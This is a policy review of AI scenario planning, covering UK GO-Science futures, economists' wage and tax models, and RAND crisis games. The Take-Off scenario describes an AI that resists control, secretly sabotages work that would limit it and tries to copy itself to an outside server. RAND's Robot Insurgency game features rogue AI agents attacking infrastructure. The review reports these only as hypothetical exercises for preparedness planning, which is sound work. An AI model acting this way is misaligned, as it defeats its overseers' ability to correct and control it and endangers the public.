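The Take-Off scenario begins when AI takes over AI research. Each system helps build a better one, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They learn continuously, rarely make mistakes and can pursue a goal over any length of time. Decades' worth of scientific discoveries arrive within a few years. The systems are far ahead of people only in certain fields, such as software and cybersecurity, so they fall slightly short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which is well above humans in every domain that matters.

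The leading American companies have partnered with the US government, which gets the newest systems first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the UK, receive limited access several months later, and the public waits longer still. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. Each side fears that even a small lead would let the other disable its defences with a cyberattack, so neither will slow down for safety.

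The leading system acquired unintended goals during training, and it resists human control. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair appears to work. Its reasoning has become too opaque to check. Officials have dismissed the warnings and given it control of critical systems because of the race.

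In this scenario, job losses worsen the loss of control over AI. Most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and those who still supervise AI struggle to understand its recommendations, so they approve almost all of them. Each approval gives the system more room to pursue its own aims. A government that assigned employment and AI security to different departments could easily miss this connection.

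Economic growth in Take-Off matches the boom after the Second World War, even though unemployment is above recession levels. In Transformation Economy, slightly less displacement wipes out most of the growth. GO-Science explains the difference by saying that in Take-Off, asset owners and the skilled workers who keep their jobs buy more luxuries, and companies invest heavily, which makes up for what the unemployed no longer buy. This is a big assumption, and GO-Science doesn't quantify it. If the asset owners saved most of their gains or spent them abroad, the British economy in Take-Off could look more like the one in Transformation Economy, with even more people out of work.

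By 2040, without government action, most of the new wealth goes to whoever controls computing power, energy and capital. Robots probably start to take over physical work as well. GO-Science says this could call into question the basic arrangement in which people work for what they need. In the most extreme case, the AI system threatens human survival.

### Jobs and security in one set

The scenarios give jobs and security about equal weight, judging by their scores. Labour displacement reaches 4 or 5 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, while security falls to 1 or 2 in Open Frontier and Take-Off.

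Transformation Economy differs most from Intelligence Rising, which a team can win by building a transformative technology safely. In Transformation Economy, the AI is mostly safe, but the crisis is still severe because people have lost their incomes and the profits have gone abroad.

GO-Science pays less attention to tax. None of its six uncertainties is about public finances, and it mentions falling income tax revenue and rising welfare spending only briefly, as consequences of lost jobs. Officials could still use the scenarios to test a tax policy, such as a Treasury plan to pay for more nurses out of income tax. The plan assumes that revenue will rise as the economy grows. It works in Augmented Growth, where wages and output rise together, but fails in Transformation Economy, where wages fall and growth is weak. In Take-Off it may fail despite very fast growth, because the gains go to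 owners of capital and many people no longer earn a wage.

GO-Science lists 13 departments and agencies that contributed to the workshops. They include the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office, but not the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. Economists also advised on the project, including Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Diane Coyle of Cambridge. GO-Science acknowledges that the scenarios concentrate on lost jobs, and suggests that policymakers give more thought to the quality and security of the jobs that remain. It also calls the effect of automation on productivity and growth uncertain, and leaves more detailed analysis to the government's Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute.

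### No odds and no British policy

GO-Science gives no probabilities for the five futures. It argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot remove uncertainty this deep. Leaving out probabilities also discourages officials from preparing only for the most likely future.

A department deciding what to fund needs to know how likely each scenario is. Suppose a scheme costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion, but only in the Take-Off scenario. It is worth funding if the chance of Take-Off is above 10%. The scenarios can show that the scheme is useful in one future and useless in the other four, but the department has to get an estimate of that chance from somewhere else. The National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, does rate how likely each one is.

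In its key findings, GO-Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, by contrast, many companies and countries compete at that level. GO-Science therefore seems to consider Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios, although it never says so.

The scenarios also leave out any response by the British government, so officials can use them to test what a policy would change. They could add generous wage insurance to Transformation Economy, for example, and ask who would be better off.

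The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing before 2030, which GO-Science itself called implausible. Other governments restrict exports, nationalise companies and decide which allies get access, while the British government does not respond to rising unemployment. Every future in the first set was difficult by design, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to the second set for balance, but in that future the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, agree on safety standards. The most hopeful of the five futures therefore seems to depend on British policy.

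### How the health department used the scenarios

GO-Science says departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. In the one case it describes in detail, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its strategies and look for actions that would make sense in several futures.

The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, and asked how well the health and care system could use it. It kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios and extended each further ahead. It then examined what each would mean for the health and care systems, patients, staff and equality. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were believable and what was missing, then revised them. The case study explains this method but names no policy that the department changed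 as a result.

The department also reinterpreted the uncertainties for health care. Global cooperation, for instance, became partly a question of whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it. The case study lists new versions of access, security, adoption and global cooperation. It lists no new version of labour displacement, though the effect on staff remained a topic for analysis.

Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier let the department concentrate on the pressures that advanced AI would put on health and care, but left it without a scenario in which AI falls short. A plan to run clinics with fewer doctors because AI will do part of their work might pass every one of these tests without showing the department what would happen to patients if the AI were less capable than hoped.

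## 2023–2026: economists' workshops and official economic scenarios

In December 2023, Anton Korinek, one of the economists who advised GO-Science, made a public case for scenario planning in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) argued that experts disagreed so widely about how quickly AI would advance that it would be unwise to base economic plans on a single future.

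He described three futures. Under business as usual, AI automates some mental work, and the people it displaces find jobs that are on average more productive. In the other two, AGI arrives in either 20 years or five. Korinek defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He took the dates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Unlike GO-Science, Korinek gave odds. He put the chance of each future at more than 10%, though he stressed how unsure he was.

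Korinek wanted governments to test their taxes, welfare systems and financial rules against each scenario. He also suggested that they start a small basic income, which they could increase if wages fell, and appoint teams of experts to regularly revise the odds of each scenario.

### How automation can raise wages and then sink them

The article drew on a model that Korinek and Suh set out in full in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks lost. They rank the tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Walking over uneven ground ranks high, although most people find it easy, while adding up a spreadsheet ranks low.

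People can do tasks of any complexity, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold, which rises as technology improves. The economy needs the whole range of tasks, and plenty of one is a poor substitute for another.

In a simple example, an economy has ten equally important tasks, 100 workers and 100 machines. A machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. At first the machines can't do any of the tasks, so ten workers do each one, output is 100 and each worker earns 1.

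Now the machines learn the three simplest tasks. About 33 machines work on each, and the workers move to the other seven tasks, about 14 on each. The work that only people can do now limits output, so an extra worker adds more to output than before. Output rises to 172 and the wage to 1.46.

When the machines can do five tasks, there are 20 machines on each automated task and 20 workers on each of the others. Workers are no longer scarcer than machines, so the wage is back to 1, which is also what a machine earns for its owner. Output has doubled since the start, to 200, and the machines' owners have received the whole gain. If the machines become able to do a sixth task, some workers have to compete with them directly, and the wage stays at 1.

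These figures come from Korinek and Suh's formulas, with the degree of substitution between tasks that they use in their simulations. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, then as long as labour is scarce:

Output: Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Wage: w = (Y × (1 − Φ) / L)²

So far the number of machines has stayed the same. In reality automation makes machines more profitable, so their owners buy more of them, which makes workers scarce again and pushes wages up. The same formulas give these wages for different numbers of machines:

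| Share of tasks that machines can do | 1 machine per worker | 4 machines per worker | 10 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.46 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.56 | 3.31 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With ten machines per worker, wages are more than three times their original level when machines can do 80% of the tasks, but most of that gain is gone when they can do 90%.

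To keep labour scarce, the number of machines per worker has to exceed Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. This threshold is 4 when machines can do 80% of tasks, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100% no number is large enough, so wages collapse however much people save and invest. If some tasks always remain for people, enough investment can in principle keep wages rising forever.

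Wages can also fall without full automation if automation outpaces investment, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains. The effect can be calculated for an economy in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a fixed percentage every year but never reaches zero. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually grow by 2% a year if that share shrinks by 1% a year. They grow by 18% if it shrinks by 9%, but by only 6% if it shrinks by 15%, because investment can't keep up. Wages collapse if the share shrinks by more than 18% a year.

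### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulated the magazine's three futures and added a fourth. Under business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow almost as fast. If AGI arrives in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it arrives in five, wages collapse after about three years, to about 64% below their starting level, and output later grows by 18% a year.

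In the fourth future, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but a long tail of tasks remains for people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as they do in the scenario where AGI arrives in five years. By about year nine, the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover. A finance minister in year four therefore can't tell from the wage figures whether people need support for five years or a permanent replacement for wages.

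The 18% growth rate is less reliable than the order of events because it depends on the assumption that, once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half its own value in output every year. Korinek and Suh also show that continued wage growth is fragile. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. But reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

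The model has a single household that owns all the labour and all the capital, so a collapse in wages makes nobody in it poor. Real households that own little besides their ability to work would be in serious trouble. Korinek responds that replacing scarce labour with plentiful machines causes both the fall in wages and the boom in output, so there should be enough money to compensate workers. A government would still have to collect that money, which would be hard if most of the profits went abroad, as in the British Transformation Economy scenario.

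### Thirty experts in Boston

Thirty economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters met in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024 to explore futures of this kind. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosted the meeting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave financial support. The organisers' summary, *Threshold 2030*, lists participants from Google, OpenAI, the United Nations, MIT, Stanford and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but none from a finance ministry, central bank or trade union.

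The participants received three descriptions of AI in 2030 and had to set aside their own views on which was likely. In the mildest, systems are better versions of those of 2024 and still act only when instructed. In the middle one, AI beats people at 95% of well-defined tasks but struggles to combine them or to deal with people. In the strongest, AI matches or surpasses people at all mental work and can take over nearly any job.

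Participants spent the first day writing about life in each world. For the strongest world, they projected unemployment as high as 40%, with governments paying a universal basic income. They expected wealth to concentrate among owners of capital, technology companies and skilled professionals, and many people to struggle for a sense of purpose once work no longer gave them one. On the second day they split into five groups and drew diagrams of cause and effect. One group studied poorer countries, using India as its test case. It expected AI to disrupt India's outsourcing industry, but thought the country's many technology workers could help it adopt AI selectively.

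The same people then forecast only mild changes: 9% fewer programmers by 2030, 6% more physicians, a 2% increase in global unemployment and no change in labour's share of world income.

These results are consistent because the forecasts didn't assume any of the three scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives the strongest scenario a 5% chance, and expects 40% unemployment if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her average forecast is 6.75%, less than two points above normal. A finance ministry that read only that average would see no reason to prepare for 40% unemployment.

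The participants disagreed most about labour's share of income. Some expected it to rise or hold steady because businesses would be slow to adopt AI and because the share had barely moved during earlier upheavals such as the arrival of the internet. Others replied that AI was already shifting from helping workers to replacing them, for example in call centres. By the end, most expected the share to be fairly stable in 2030 but were much less confident about later years. The participants also found that researchers had described the possible damage at length but had produced few concrete policies to deal with it.

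### Conferences, from San Francisco to Washington

Academic economists were starting to treat the subject as a field of its own. In January 2025 Korinek organised a conference in San Francisco on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Anthropic's chief executive took part, according to UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* Korinek had also served on an expert panel that wrote a report for the G7 group of rich democracies, according to UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025). Economists met again at Stanford in September 2025.

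In mid-2026 the Windfall Trust, which publishes a newsletter on AI economics, brought more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy to the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington to respond to a hypothetical future. The Trust's *Brief #13* describes the scenario, which is set in 2030. Economic growth has nearly doubled, but underemployment has risen from 8% to 14%, and graduates are among those affected.

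The policymakers present predicted more unrest and fewer births, and thought retraining wouldn't be enough. Participants discussed a universal basic income, taxes on AI companies and state investment funds. The Boston group had associated these policies with its most extreme future, but in this scenario the machines don't surpass everyone and the economy is doing well by the usual measures. The Trust planned another workshop with the Bank of Korea for July.

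### Central banks, the IMF and the Treasury

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described two hypothetical futures in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025). He said that the views were his own and that neither future was a prediction. In the incremental one, AI mostly helps people do their existing work, and the economy grows faster. In the transformative one, AI directs scientific research instead of just analysing the data, and can do things that people can't. Some jobs disappear, and a few companies that control the breakthroughs may dominate their markets. Barr warned that AI could concentrate political as well as economic power.

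A year later, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described a starker scenario, a "jobless boom" in which AI replaces many professional and service workers while robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. Output soars, and a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable. Society would then have to rethink its safety net so that the gains didn't all go to a small group.

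Barr acknowledged that his own institution could do little in that case. A central bank can cut interest rates when people lose their jobs in an ordinary recession, but lower rates won't bring back work that machines do better. He added that officials might struggle to tell the two kinds of unemployment apart as they happened.

The IMF held its own exercise on 10 and 11 December 2025, in a workshop with Korinek's research group at the University of Virginia, the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. The first day was open to all IMF staff, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, gave the main speech. On the second day, invited guests met in private for half a day, according to the IMF (2025) agenda. They assumed that AI could do many mental and manual tasks, and worked through how it might spread over the next five years and what that would mean for economies and financial systems.

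The resulting note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in April 2026. In its summary, the IMF calls for governments to treat AI as a "macro-critical transition" rather than a standard technology shock. The IMF calls something macro-critical if it can affect a country's overall economic stability, which the Fund examines in its regular reviews of members. This differs from earlier advice in emphasis. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo et al., 2024) had already told governments to prepare their tax and welfare systems for both business as usual and highly disruptive scenarios.

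Britain's Treasury and science department set up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026. According to its prospectus, AI Economics Institute (2026), its job is to collect evidence on how AI is affecting the economy and to build models and scenarios of what AI might do next. Windfall Trust reported that more than thirty companies, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to share data on how they use AI. The institute gives the Treasury a permanent role in work that GO-Science had largely handled outside the ministry.

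### What the tax office would see

Few of these exercises quantify the effects on public finances. In World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, Dynan and her co-authors describe four scenarios for the US budget. In the first, AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion. In the second, it benefits only the top fifth. The third adds heavy job losses, offset by extra work elsewhere. In the fourth, growth is even faster, many job losses are permanent, and only owners of capital gain.

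Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, supply figures that show why the fourth kind of future would strain a tax system. They model modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States up to 2030, and attach no probabilities:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

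In the extreme case labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%, and almost one in five workers in mental occupations is unemployed.

A government that taxed wages at 25% and capital income at 15% would collect 21 when output is 100 and wages are 60. In the extreme case, output is 132, with wages of about 59 and capital income of about 73, and the same rates would raise almost 26. Revenue would grow by less than the economy, and the government would have far more unemployed people to support. To keep its share of national income, it would have to raise taxes on capital, which owners can often move abroad more easily than workers can move.

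The extreme case also falls well short of AGI. AI does almost half of today's mental work, and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Pay for electricians, builders and others outside the mental occupations therefore ends up 34% higher than it would have been without AI, while pay in the mental occupations ends up 11.5% lower. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the fall in spending that wipes out most of the growth in GO-Science's Transformation Economy.

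The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI and has its own policy proposals, though the researchers say they are expressing their own views.

### Three different shocks

An official "AI scenario" can be about machines that surpass people, about ordinary automation, or about AI that disappoints its investors. Sorted this way, the scenarios look like this:

| Source | AI surpasses people at most mental work | Ordinary automation | AI disappoints |
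|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek, 2023 | AGI in 20 years; AGI in five | Business as usual | None |
| Threshold 2030 | AI better at all mental work | Better versions of 2024 systems; AI better at 95% of well-defined tasks | None |
| Barr, 2025 | Transformative change | Incremental progress | A market correction, as a risk of incremental progress |
| Barr, 2026 | Jobless boom, without a stated threshold | Gradual adoption | Stalled progress or an AI bust |
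| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | None | Modest, substantial and extreme change | None |

The IMF's closed exercise is hard to classify, since AI that does "many" tasks might still be worse than people at most of them. Much official modelling is easier to classify. A study of Europe that draws on IMF staff calculations estimates five-year productivity gains based on "existing economic structures", which rules out a transformed economy. Korinek and colleagues cite OECD estimates that are about the size of their own modest case.

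Preparing for an AI bust is almost the opposite of preparing for a jobless boom. In Barr's bust scenario, progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or money, and the danger shifts from workers to the lenders and investors who paid for the data centres. A bank that has tested itself against a crash in AI shares may still know very little about how its mortgage customers would cope if AI succeeded and they lost their jobs.

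Technology companies' spending on data centres is consistent with either a coming boom or overbuilding. A paper by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, summarised by Windfall Trust, estimates that the spending makes sense only if the companies expect a productivity gain of about 170% in the AI sector. The more the actual gain falls short of that, the more their shares could drop.

These scenarios reflect less independent agreement than the number of institutions suggests. Korinek advised GO-Science and the G7, organised the San Francisco conference and worked with the IMF on its exercise, and Barr cited him in 2025. He also spoke at the Bank of England in June 2026, and his slides for *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026) listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations. He may well be right, but if his models leave something out, several official bodies could all miss it.

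### The case for waiting

Many economists doubt that anything so dramatic is coming. The Wall Street Journal asked prominent economists whether AI was already reducing employment, and they split almost evenly three ways, according to Windfall Trust. Jason Furman judged the overall effect "small to zero". Daron Acemoglu of MIT has estimated that AI will add only about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade. If that is roughly right, unemployment will barely change and existing job centres can cope. In that case, a government that spent the decade designing a new welfare state would have neglected more ordinary problems, such as young people struggling to find a first job.

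Barr's reading of the evidence in early 2026 partly supports the doubters. He found no substantial effect on total employment, although some young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development, seemed to be losing out. The research fitted his gradual scenario best, and he expected disruption to be painful but relatively short.

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) covers a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, yet most experts didn't expect AI to transform the economy in the near term. Much of the dispute over AI's economic effects is therefore about how quickly firms will reorganise around capable AI, which economists know more about than AI researchers do.

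Acemoglu and Simon Johnson raised a different objection in an article that the IMF published in 2023, in the same issue as Korinek's. They argued that the drive toward automation is dangerous and that AI must complement workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Suh's basic model treats the advance of automation as coming from outside the economy. If governments can steer it, it is a mistake for a ministry to prepare only to compensate the losers. The two sides partly agree, however, since Korinek and Suh also calculate that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, though with growing losses in output. Johnson now chairs the British AI Economics Institute, so its scenarios may well include policies that change the technology's direction.

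Waiting for clearer evidence has a drawback, because the three cases that Korinek and colleagues model diverge almost entirely after 2027. Quiet employment figures in 2026 therefore fit the extreme case about as well as the modest one. This weakens the case for treating the figures as reassurance, but it gives no reason to believe in the extreme case. David Autor, another economist in the Wall Street Journal's survey, expects effects within five to ten years and thinks institutions are unprepared.

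How much a government should prepare depends on which measures take years to build and which it can improvise. It can change a tax rate in a single budget, but to pay every household a basic income it needs reliable records of who lives where and how to pay them. If it starts collecting those records after wages have fallen, the payments will come late.

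## 2025–2026: American crisis games on attack, pandemic and loss of control

Researchers at RAND doubt that the American government will have many of its preparations ready in time. In December 2023 RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which brought together technologists, diplomats, economists and philosophers to study how the government should respond if AGI emerges. The initiative treats AI that can replace or outdo people as technically credible. According to Mitre and Predd, a country that assumed otherwise would risk being "intellectually bankrupt" when AGI arrived.

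Besides Tsunami, RAND's game about relations between states, the initiative runs a series of short crisis games called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the government will probably make policy one crisis at a time rather than mainly in advance. It can still use games to practise for those crises without knowing which ones will occur.

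### How a Day After game works

RAND developed the Day After method for earlier security problems and described it in a 2003 book on defence planning. The AI version lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare, so RAND can run the same scenario many times with different people.

The players usually act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and the facilitator plays the National Security Adviser, who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury or the State Department, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the script says otherwise, politics, technology and the weak points in the country's networks are the same as today, so players can't rely on a law or an agency that doesn't exist yet.

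A game goes through these steps:

1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and they ask questions.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president.
3. The expert returns with news that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and the players decide again.
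4. The facilitator asks whether their first decisions still look right. In some games the players also work backwards to what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

A notetaker records the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the playbooks they thought should already exist. For example, if players spent twenty minutes arguing over whether a foreign army or a criminal gang had attacked a power station, the issue would be attribution (working out who is responsible). The capability might be a team that can trace an attack within hours, and the playbook would list whom that team calls first.

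The notetaker also writes down needs that the discussion implies but nobody states. Identifying these depends a good deal on the notetaker's judgement. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report. For a later synthesis, the analysts used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*.

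### An attack with no known attacker

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The game opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government doesn't know who is responsible.

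In all four games, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

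The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close help with a rogue AI.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why attribution mattered so much to them. The attacker is either China or a rogue AI agent. Mobilising against China might be worth 10 points if China is the attacker and −20 if it isn't. Asking for China's help might be worth 10 points if the attacker is a rogue agent and −20 if it is China. Isolating suspect data centres and strengthening defences might be worth 3 points either way.

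If the players think there is a 50% chance that China is responsible, mobilising and asking for help are each worth −5 points on average, so the cautious option is best. Mobilising becomes the best choice only when they are more than about 77% sure. If they knew the attacker from the start, they could always choose the response worth 10 points.

The players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

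They also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. In the same example, the cautious option might be worth −5 points instead of 3 if waiting is likely to bring a second wave of attacks. Mobilising then becomes the best choice as soon as China seems more likely than not to be responsible, so a president who expects another attack soon may go to war on much weaker evidence.

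### What to switch off

Players in every game wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or which to disconnect first. Without a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but wanted more detail about what was vulnerable and how to take it offline.

Private companies build and run most of these machines, and many of the robots may come from abroad, so a shutdown would need the cooperation of firms in several countries. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since hackers might already control the software. Players in two games raised concerns about security and civil rights. A hacker or an authoritarian government could also use a switch that lets officials stop every delivery van in a city.

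The players in Robot Insurgency expected their emergency measures to do wider social and economic damage, but didn't know how much, and asked for more analysis. The game went little further into economics. If a shutdown closed warehouses for a month, somebody would have to decide whether the staff still got paid, but Smith and colleagues list no playbook for that.

### The attacker turns out to be AI

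In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and started taking over factories. Nobody knows what they want, and they don't communicate.

The players now had the attribution they wanted, but many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Faster attribution would therefore have helped only if the government could act before the agents spread, or if essential services could survive without the infected networks, so the players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

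In all four games, players wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. These weapons would probably also damage equipment that hospitals and water plants need, so it was again important to know exactly what to target.

They also agreed on working with China and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. In one game, players noticed that the agents had probably compromised most of the world's telecommunications, so officials might have no safe way to call anyone. The players asked for a separate, secure system.

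Players disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some thought the threat was large enough to justify a kind of civil defence, in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery, and could make the crisis worse. The two groups that discussed the question did not settle it, but agreed that the government needed a plan for talking to the public.

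In every game, some players argued that only AI could defend against attacks like these, and wanted a plan for developing defensive AI quickly during a crisis. Such a plan could easily conflict with the plan to isolate data centres, because defensive AI would need data centres to run in. Players also wanted to capture copies of the rogue system and study its motives, but many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies.

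### Who played, who was invited and who paid

The four groups that played Robot Insurgency were very different:

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

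Analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats. In the third game, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. Any point that came up in all four games, such as the need for attribution, was therefore not limited to one unusual group. But Smith and colleagues don't compare the officials' decisions with the analysts', so their report can't show whether experience in government changes how people respond.

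RAND first looked for officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, and finally people recommended by invitees or RAND's experts and policymakers already interested in AI. Smith and colleagues list the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies, but not the Department of Labor. Someone who runs unemployment insurance and has never worked on AI would have been unlikely to be invited.

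RAND paid for these games with its operating income and gifts. It names eight donors: Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several of them also fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, but they can still affect which subjects get studied. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large, although it is unclear how it would happen.

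### Two Moonshots and a company's claim

Predd and colleagues summarise six games of Two Moonshots, which starts with a race to build AGI instead of an attack. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building it within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

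Players had to judge whether either claim was believable. A company that wants public money has a reason to call its product AGI, and there is no agreed test to disprove it. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies before one asked for help.

Much of the discussion was about what was holding the companies back. Players often recommended investing in them and relaxing energy regulations. They also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

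Players disagreed most sharply over China. Those who thought falling behind was a bigger danger than AI itself wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American work. Others, more worried about safety, were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

Players disagreed about how much time they had because they meant different things by AGI. Someone who imagines a system that rapidly improves itself may think the president has days, while someone who imagines software that can do a competent office worker's job may think he has years.

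Players who thought whoever built such AI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to respond so fast that it would have to bypass its usual procedures. This is risky because those procedures give officials a chance to check whether the company's claim is true. If the claim were false, the United States might provoke China and hand over classified data for nothing.

Two Moonshots is much closer to the military games in its roles and recommendations, although its starting event is neither clearly military nor clearly economic. RAND's published key takeaways do not cover how a working AGI would affect jobs or tax revenue.

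### Cyber Surprise and the pressure to act early

RAND also ran six games of Cyber Surprise in 2025, with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the scenario. American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that automates software engineering, including finding and repairing weaknesses in code. American spies have long used such weaknesses to get into Chinese networks, and they begin to lose that access as LING MAO repairs the code.

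Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon, threatening the island's production of computer chips. The evidence suggests that China is responsible but doesn't prove it. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

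Many players argued for aggressive action anyway, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Players proposed sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished, and some suggested acquiring the model itself through an intelligence operation.

Suppose, for example, that American agencies have 100 secret ways into Chinese networks and that LING MAO closes half of the remaining ones each day. The agencies would have about 12 left after three days and probably none after a week. A ten-day investigation might prove who was responsible for the attacks, but by then the president could no longer respond through those networks. The pressure to respond quickly comes from the loss of access, so it would be just as strong if China had nothing to do with the attacks.

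Players in Robot Insurgency were similarly unsure who the attacker was, but they looked for responses that would be safe whoever was to blame. One likely reason for the difference is the order of events. Players in Cyber Surprise heard about LING MAO, a powerful Chinese weapon, before any attack, while players in Robot Insurgency started with 26 deaths and no explanation. The two games also had different players, so the comparison can't show that the order caused the difference. RAND could test this by giving some groups the Cyber Surprise attacks first and the news about LING MAO afterwards.

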